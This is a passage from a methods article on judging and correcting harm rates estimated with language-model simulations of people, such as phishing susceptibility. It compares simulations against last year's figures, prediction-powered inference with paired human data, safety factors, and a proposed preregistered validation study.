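Economists have begun to use language models as agents, but so far they have mostly returned to the older kind of test. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city in which language models play the households, firms, government and central bank. People move in over the first three years, and the city then runs for another 12 simulated years. The simulation reproduced all six of the textbook economic patterns that the researchers checked.

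Two of the six were Okun's law, which links higher unemployment to lower output, and Engel's law, the tendency of poorer households to spend a larger share of their income on necessities such as food. The simulation's design makes both likely whatever the language models output. A formula calculates each firm's output from its workers and equipment, so output tends to fall when firms employ fewer people. Every household also has to spend a minimum amount on certain essentials, which takes a larger share of a small income. The models were presumably also trained on text about both laws.

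Reproducing Okun's law also doesn't distinguish one simulator from another. Feng and colleagues report that two earlier models with hand-written rules reproduced it, as did EconAgent, an earlier economy of LLM agents. The researchers did not calibrate SimCity to real data and don't present it as a prediction of a real economy.

*Shachi* (2025) shows that such patterns reveal little about levels. It reran EconAgent with different language models, using 100 agents over 240 simulated months. GDP, unemployment, inflation and inequality developed differently depending on the model, much as the fraud rate did in Ren and colleagues' benchmark.

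*Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It scores a simulated economy on how closely its ups and downs resemble real ones and whether its booms and recessions happen at the right times. Timing is harder to match than a textbook pattern, but a language model may have memorized when past recessions happened. A simulation could also time every recession correctly and still get the unemployment rate wrong.

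### Last year's figure as the benchmark

For a harm rate, the equivalent of the autoregression is a no-change baseline, which reuses last year's figure from the same survey or field test. This baseline needs no modelling and already reflects real people's exposure and susceptibility, so a simulation that repeatedly predicts unseen data more accurately provides real evidence about the level of the rate.

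A simple score is

relative error = average error of the simulation ÷ average error of last year's figure

where a value below 1 means that the simulation did better. In this invented example, a simulation estimates how many people will lose money to four scams:

| Scam | Last year's rate | Simulated rate | This year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake parcel texts | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fake job offers | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
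| Fake investments | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Romance scams | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The simulation correctly ranks the scams and identifies job offers as a growing problem. But its average error is 0.275 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for last year's figures, so its relative error is 1.8. It is more accurate than last year's figures only for job offers, where the real rate changed most. One such success could be chance, but repeated successes would make the simulation useful for spotting scams that are about to grow.

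The comparison is fair only if both years use the same definition and method. Replacing the BJS survey with the FTC's would make fraud appear to rise thirteenfold, and a simulation whose estimate was too high could then come closer than last year's figure. Phishing tests should also use equally difficult emails in both years. The BJS rate of 1.25% has a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points, so a single survey can't show that a simulation is better by only 0.05 points.

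Researchers also need to say whether the simulation used last year's figure. If they tuned it to reproduce that figure, it starts with the same information as the benchmark and can only do better by predicting how the figure will change. Poledna and colleagues tuned their model this way, and it predicted GDP no better than the autoregression did. A simulation that came close to the real rate without any data on past harm would be more impressive, because it might also work for a threat with no record.

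A new scam has no figure from last year, but researchers can use the figure for the most similar older scam. For the job scam in which victims first earn money from small online tasks, the benchmark could be last year's loss rate for ordinary fake job offers.

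## Correcting a simulated rate with human data

Researchers can compare a simulation with last year's figure, but they can also combine it with new human data. They observe a few hundred real people, simulate those same people and many others, and measure the simulation's error by comparing each real person with their simulated counterpart. Correcting for that error can produce an unbiased harm rate even when the simulation is badly biased. In the studies so far, however, the simulated people have added little information beyond what the real people provided.

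### Pairing real people with their simulated versions

Suppose a large employer sends a harmless fake scam message to 500 randomly chosen employees, and 5% of them hand over a password. A language model also simulates each of these 500 from a profile of that person, and 13% of the simulated employees hand over a password. The employer then simulates another 10,000 randomly chosen employees who never received the message, and 12% of these simulated employees hand over a password.

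Among the 500, the simulated rate is 8 percentage points too high. If the error is about the same for the other 10,000, their real rate would be about 12% minus 8 points, or 4%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, extended it to what they call mixed-subjects designs, which combine human participants with simulated ones. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace the approach's logic to the difference estimator, a classical method in survey statistics.

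The general formula is

corrected rate = human rate + w × (simulated rate among the 10,000 − simulated rate among the 500)

where w is the weight given to the simulation. With w = 1, the corrected rate is 5% + (12% − 13%) = 4%, as before. With w = 0, it is the human rate of 5%.

The part in brackets compares two groups of simulated people. Both represent random samples of the same workforce, so the difference between them is zero on average. The correction therefore adds no bias for any fixed weight. If both simulated rates were 20 points higher, the corrected rate would be the same, so its level comes entirely from the real employees. The simulation only helps to judge whether the 500 happen to be unusually careful or careless. The simulated versions of the 500 gave in slightly more often than the 10,000 did, which suggests that the 500 are slightly more susceptible than average, so the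 correction lowers the estimate.

### How much weight the simulation deserves

The full correction can do more harm than good. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = Var(real − w × simulated) ÷ n + w² × Var(simulated) ÷ N

where n is the number of real people (500) and N is the number of extra simulated ones (10,000). The first term depends on r, the correlation between what real people do and what their simulated versions do.

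If r is 0.2 in the example, about 11 of the 25 employees who handed over a password have simulated versions who did the same, compared with about 3 if the simulated victims had been chosen at random. But the other 54 simulated victims represent employees who gave nothing away. With w = 1, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.65 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for the human data alone, so the employer would have been better off ignoring the simulation.

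Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by choosing the weight that makes the variance as small as possible. For a simple rate, that weight is

w = r × (standard deviation of real outcomes ÷ standard deviation of simulated outcomes) ÷ (1 + n/N)

In the example, it is about 0.12 and the corrected rate is 4.9%. The variance is the human-only variance multiplied by 1 − r²/(1 + n/N), which is 0.96. A sample of 520 real people would give the same precision, so the 10,000 simulated employees add as much precision as about 20 more real ones.

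| Correlation between real and simulated outcomes | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of extra real people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 90 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 260 |

A simulation that gives only yes-or-no answers cannot achieve the result in the last row. It produces 65 victims among the 500 employees, but only 25 are real victims, so at least 40 of the simulated ones are false alarms. This limits the correlation to about 0.59. To get a higher correlation, the language model would have to estimate each employee's probability of handing over the password. Using the full weight of 1 would improve on the human data only if the correlation were above about 0.81, so it could never help in this example with yes-or-no answers.

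Simulating more people hardly changes the result. At a correlation of 0.2, the first 10,000 simulated employees would be worth about 20 real ones, and adding a million more would raise that only to about 21. If testing a real employee costs $5, the first 10,000 save about $100, so simulating them saves money only if each costs less than about a cent.

The correction is also unreliable when the human sample contains very few victims. If 2% of people fall for a scam, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no victims. The employer could not estimate the correlation from such a sample. With a fixed weight of 1, the estimated harm rate could be negative, for example 0% + (12% − 14%) = −2%.

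### Measured gains

Published gains are mostly at the low end of this range. In their largest test, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested three survey questions, one on diet and two on opinions, with 100 human answers each. Without correction, the averages from four simulation methods were wrong by 35% to 86%. Correction with the best weight reduced this error to between 3% and 5%. Most of the improvement must come from the human answers, because the simulated ones added only 1% to 14% to the effective sample size. With a weight of 1, the simulated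 answers reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average.

Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of human answers. Using most of them for correction gave much better estimates than using them all to fine-tune the model, as researchers often do.

Wei and Zhu ran the broadest test, which covered 83 outcomes from two large US surveys and used more than three million census-type records for the simulated part. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased it by about 7% to 12% on average, and by about 35% for a few outcomes, such as self-rated health. An employer that already has records of earlier phishing tests should therefore try a conventional model before paying for simulated employees.

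Wang and colleagues studied digital twins, which have much richer profiles. Across 12 classic psychology experiments, the median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. In the employer's example, the highest value would make the 10,000 simulated employees worth about 34 real ones, and the median would make them worth less than one. The researchers also tested whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. That requires a correlation of about 0.32, and at the original study sizes the twins failed in all 500 attempts for each experiment.

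These correlations measure how well the twins predict differences between individuals, which is separate from realism. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice changes people's answers, the human effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' effect was 0.94. The correlation within each group was 0.003, so the twins reproduced the average effect but gave almost no information about which people would respond more or less than average. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. A correction can fix that kind of error, but it can't create the information about individuals that was missing in the framing experiment.

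Better models may increase these gains, but only up to a limit. Jessica Hullman explains in a 2025 blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, that human behaviour is noisy, which limits how well any model could predict it. For example, whether an employee clicks may depend on whether the email arrives just before a meeting, a detail that no profile contains.

### When simulated responses count as evidence

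Researchers sometimes skip the correction because their simulation has matched human results before. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it isn't enough for confirmatory research, which tests a specific claim. They set out two conditions under which simulated responses could replace human ones, drawing on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues.

The first condition is that the model's training data must not contain the scenarios the researchers want to study. Otherwise the model could match the human data by recalling it. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers would have to use either models with open training data or scenarios newer than the model.

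The second condition is that the simulation's errors must not bias the estimate. For a harm rate, the number of people wrongly simulated as victims must equal the number of real victims the simulation misses. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. If 5% of people fall for a scam, a simulation in which nobody does is correct for 95% of people but gives a harm rate of zero. To estimate the effect of a warning, the errors must also be the same with and without it. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predictions were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

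*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used digital twins, built with GPT-5.4 and very detailed profiles, to simulate two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy. The uncorrected twins gave substantially biased estimates of both effects.

A new scam meets the first condition because no existing model's training data can describe it. But there are no human results to check the second against. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers who were confident that the second condition held would no longer need the simulation.

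They therefore accept uncorrected simulations for exploration, such as finding flaws in a questionnaire or choosing which idea to test on people. For confirmatory claims, they recommend combining simulated responses with human ones. Such claims would include a harm rate used for budgeting.

They also question their own recommendation, since researchers with enough human data to estimate the simulation's error might be just as happy with the human data alone. The employer probably would be, because adding the simulation only gives the precision of a sample of 520 people instead of 500. The simulation could be more useful in a health trial where each participant costs thousands of dollars and the model predicts individuals well.

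### Multiplying by a safety factor

A simpler rule uses no human data. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a simple setting and larger for a complex setting.

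Reid and colleagues wrote this rule for companies that test their own AI agents, which can reasonably expect more failures in the real world than in a tidy test environment. The rule fails for simulated people because the simulation can also overestimate the rate. Correcting the employer's simulated rate of 13% takes a factor of about 0.4. A factor of 2 would raise it to 26%, more than five times the real rate.

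Large factors can also give impossible results. In Ren and colleagues' fraud benchmark, 11% of simulated users lost money, and a factor of 10 would raise that to 110%. Multiplying the odds instead of the rate would give about 55%, but it would still assume that the simulation underestimates the real rate. If a simulation produces no victims, any factor leaves the rate at zero. Reid and colleagues warn about this problem themselves, because a simulation can easily miss rare failures.

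Engineers can be generous with safety factors because a bridge that is stronger than necessary only costs more. An exaggerated harm rate can also lead an agency to spend money fighting one scam that it then can't spend fighting another. An agency that applied different factors to two threats could also reverse their ranking without new evidence about either.

A factor is easier to defend if it comes from paired data. In the employer's example, that factor is 5/13, so the estimate for the 10,000 is 12% × 5/13 = 4.6%.

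### A new threat with no human data

Prediction-powered inference requires data from some people who have faced the same threat. For a new threat, researchers can only reuse a correction from older ones, and Hullman writes in another blog post that "for brand new scenarios we're stuck with heuristic approaches". A reused correction works only if the simulation's error is stable from one threat to the next.

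It also matters what stays stable. Suppose the employer's test used an old lure (the story that a phishing message tells), with a simulated rate of 13% and a real rate of 5%. Three simple corrections all turn 13% into 5%, but they give very different results for new lures:

| Correction learned from the old lure | New lure with a simulated rate of 6% | New lure with a simulated rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
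| Subtract 8 percentage points | −2% | 22% |
| Multiply the rate by 5/13 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Multiply the odds by 0.35 | 2.2% | 13.1% |

The employer can't tell from one old lure which correction is right. More old lures would help, and would also show how much the error varies. Say the employer has tested five, and the simulated rate was 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 times the real one. For a new lure with a simulated rate of 12%, these ratios give estimated real rates from 3% to 8%. Even if the new lure is no more unusual than the old ones, there is a one-in-three chance that its ratio falls outside that range of ratios. To reduce that chance to 5%, the employer would need 39 old lures. Simulating more employees wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the differences between lures.

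The new lure may well be more unusual. A model's training data probably includes many warnings about fake parcel texts and none about a scam invented last month, so its simulated employees could be too cautious about the parcel texts and too trusting of the new scam. Choi and colleagues' results also give reason for doubt, because the simulations that were most accurate on belief in false claims were not the most accurate on sharing them.

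Wang and colleagues measured the error of six models on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, then used it to correct the answers of simulated members of a different sample. Nobody had asked the second sample those questions, so the researchers could only compare the results with the first sample's answers. The correction usually brought the estimates closer to those answers, but it moved them further away for one model using profiles that listed only party. When the researchers estimated the weight from a limited number of human answers, the result was often less precise than the human data alone.

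Hullman and colleagues describe a safer way to apply a correction measured on some scenarios to others. Researchers first define a complete set of scenarios, then choose at random which ones to test on people. For example, they could combine ten senders, five stories and four deadlines into 200 phishing messages and send 40 of them to real employees. The model's average error on those 40 is a fair estimate of its average error on all 200, even if it has memorised some of them. The estimate covers untested combinations of these senders, stories and deadlines, but not a scam that the researchers left out of the set.

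The best response to a new threat is often a quick test on a few people. If 10 out of 200 employees fall for a harmless imitation of the threat, the 95% confidence interval for the real rate is about 3% to 9%. This range is similar to the one from the five old lures, but it is much more reliable and doesn't assume a stable error. A language model may help at this stage because it needs no earlier data on the same question. In Wei and Zhu's test on self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted individual answers about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. The employer could use such predictions to get a slightly more precise estimate from its 200 tests.

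### A study that would test the transfer

Researchers could test whether the error is stable by extending the earlier idea of sending the same emails to real and simulated employees. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting the whole procedure and generating the predictions before collecting the human data used to validate them. Researchers could do this in a phishing campaign at an employer with 13,000 staff, slightly more than in Rozema and Davis's experiment.

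1. The researchers write 16 lures based on familiar scams and 8 based on scams that first appeared after the language model's training ended.
2. They send each familiar lure to 500 randomly chosen employees and record who clicks and who enters a password. They also simulate the same employees receiving the same lures.
3. They use these pairs to choose a correction, then fix the model version, the profiles, the prompts and the correction.
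4. They register a predicted rate and a 95% interval for each new lure in a public archive, before anyone receives it.
5. They send each new lure to another 500 employees, and repeat two of the familiar lures with 500 new recipients each.

The two repeated lures show whether the workforce has changed, for example because colleagues have talked about the first wave. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell whether a prediction failed because of the new lures or because employees had become more cautious. Everyone in a wave should receive their message at about the same time, so that early recipients can't warn the rest.

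For a lure that fools 5% of recipients, a group of 500 gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an error of 8 points on a single lure. If all eight new lures had similar rates, the researchers would know the average error to within about 0.7 points. The registered intervals must account for both chance variation in a group of 500 and uncertainty in the correction. If they do so correctly, and the lures' errors are independent, three or more of the eight observed rates would fall outside their intervals less than 1% of the time.

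The researchers should also register a simple competing prediction, such as the average rate for the familiar lures. If they use some employees' results to choose the model or the prompts, those employees count towards the human data the simulation needs, as Wang and colleagues point out. The researchers can't also use those employees' data for the final test.

If the correction worked for both kinds of lure, the employer could cautiously use it for the next new scam, and other employers could repeat the study to check whether it works for their staff. If it worked only for the familiar lures, the simulation might still help compare variations on known scams. If the error varied widely even among the familiar lures, the employer should test each new lure on real people before quoting a rate.
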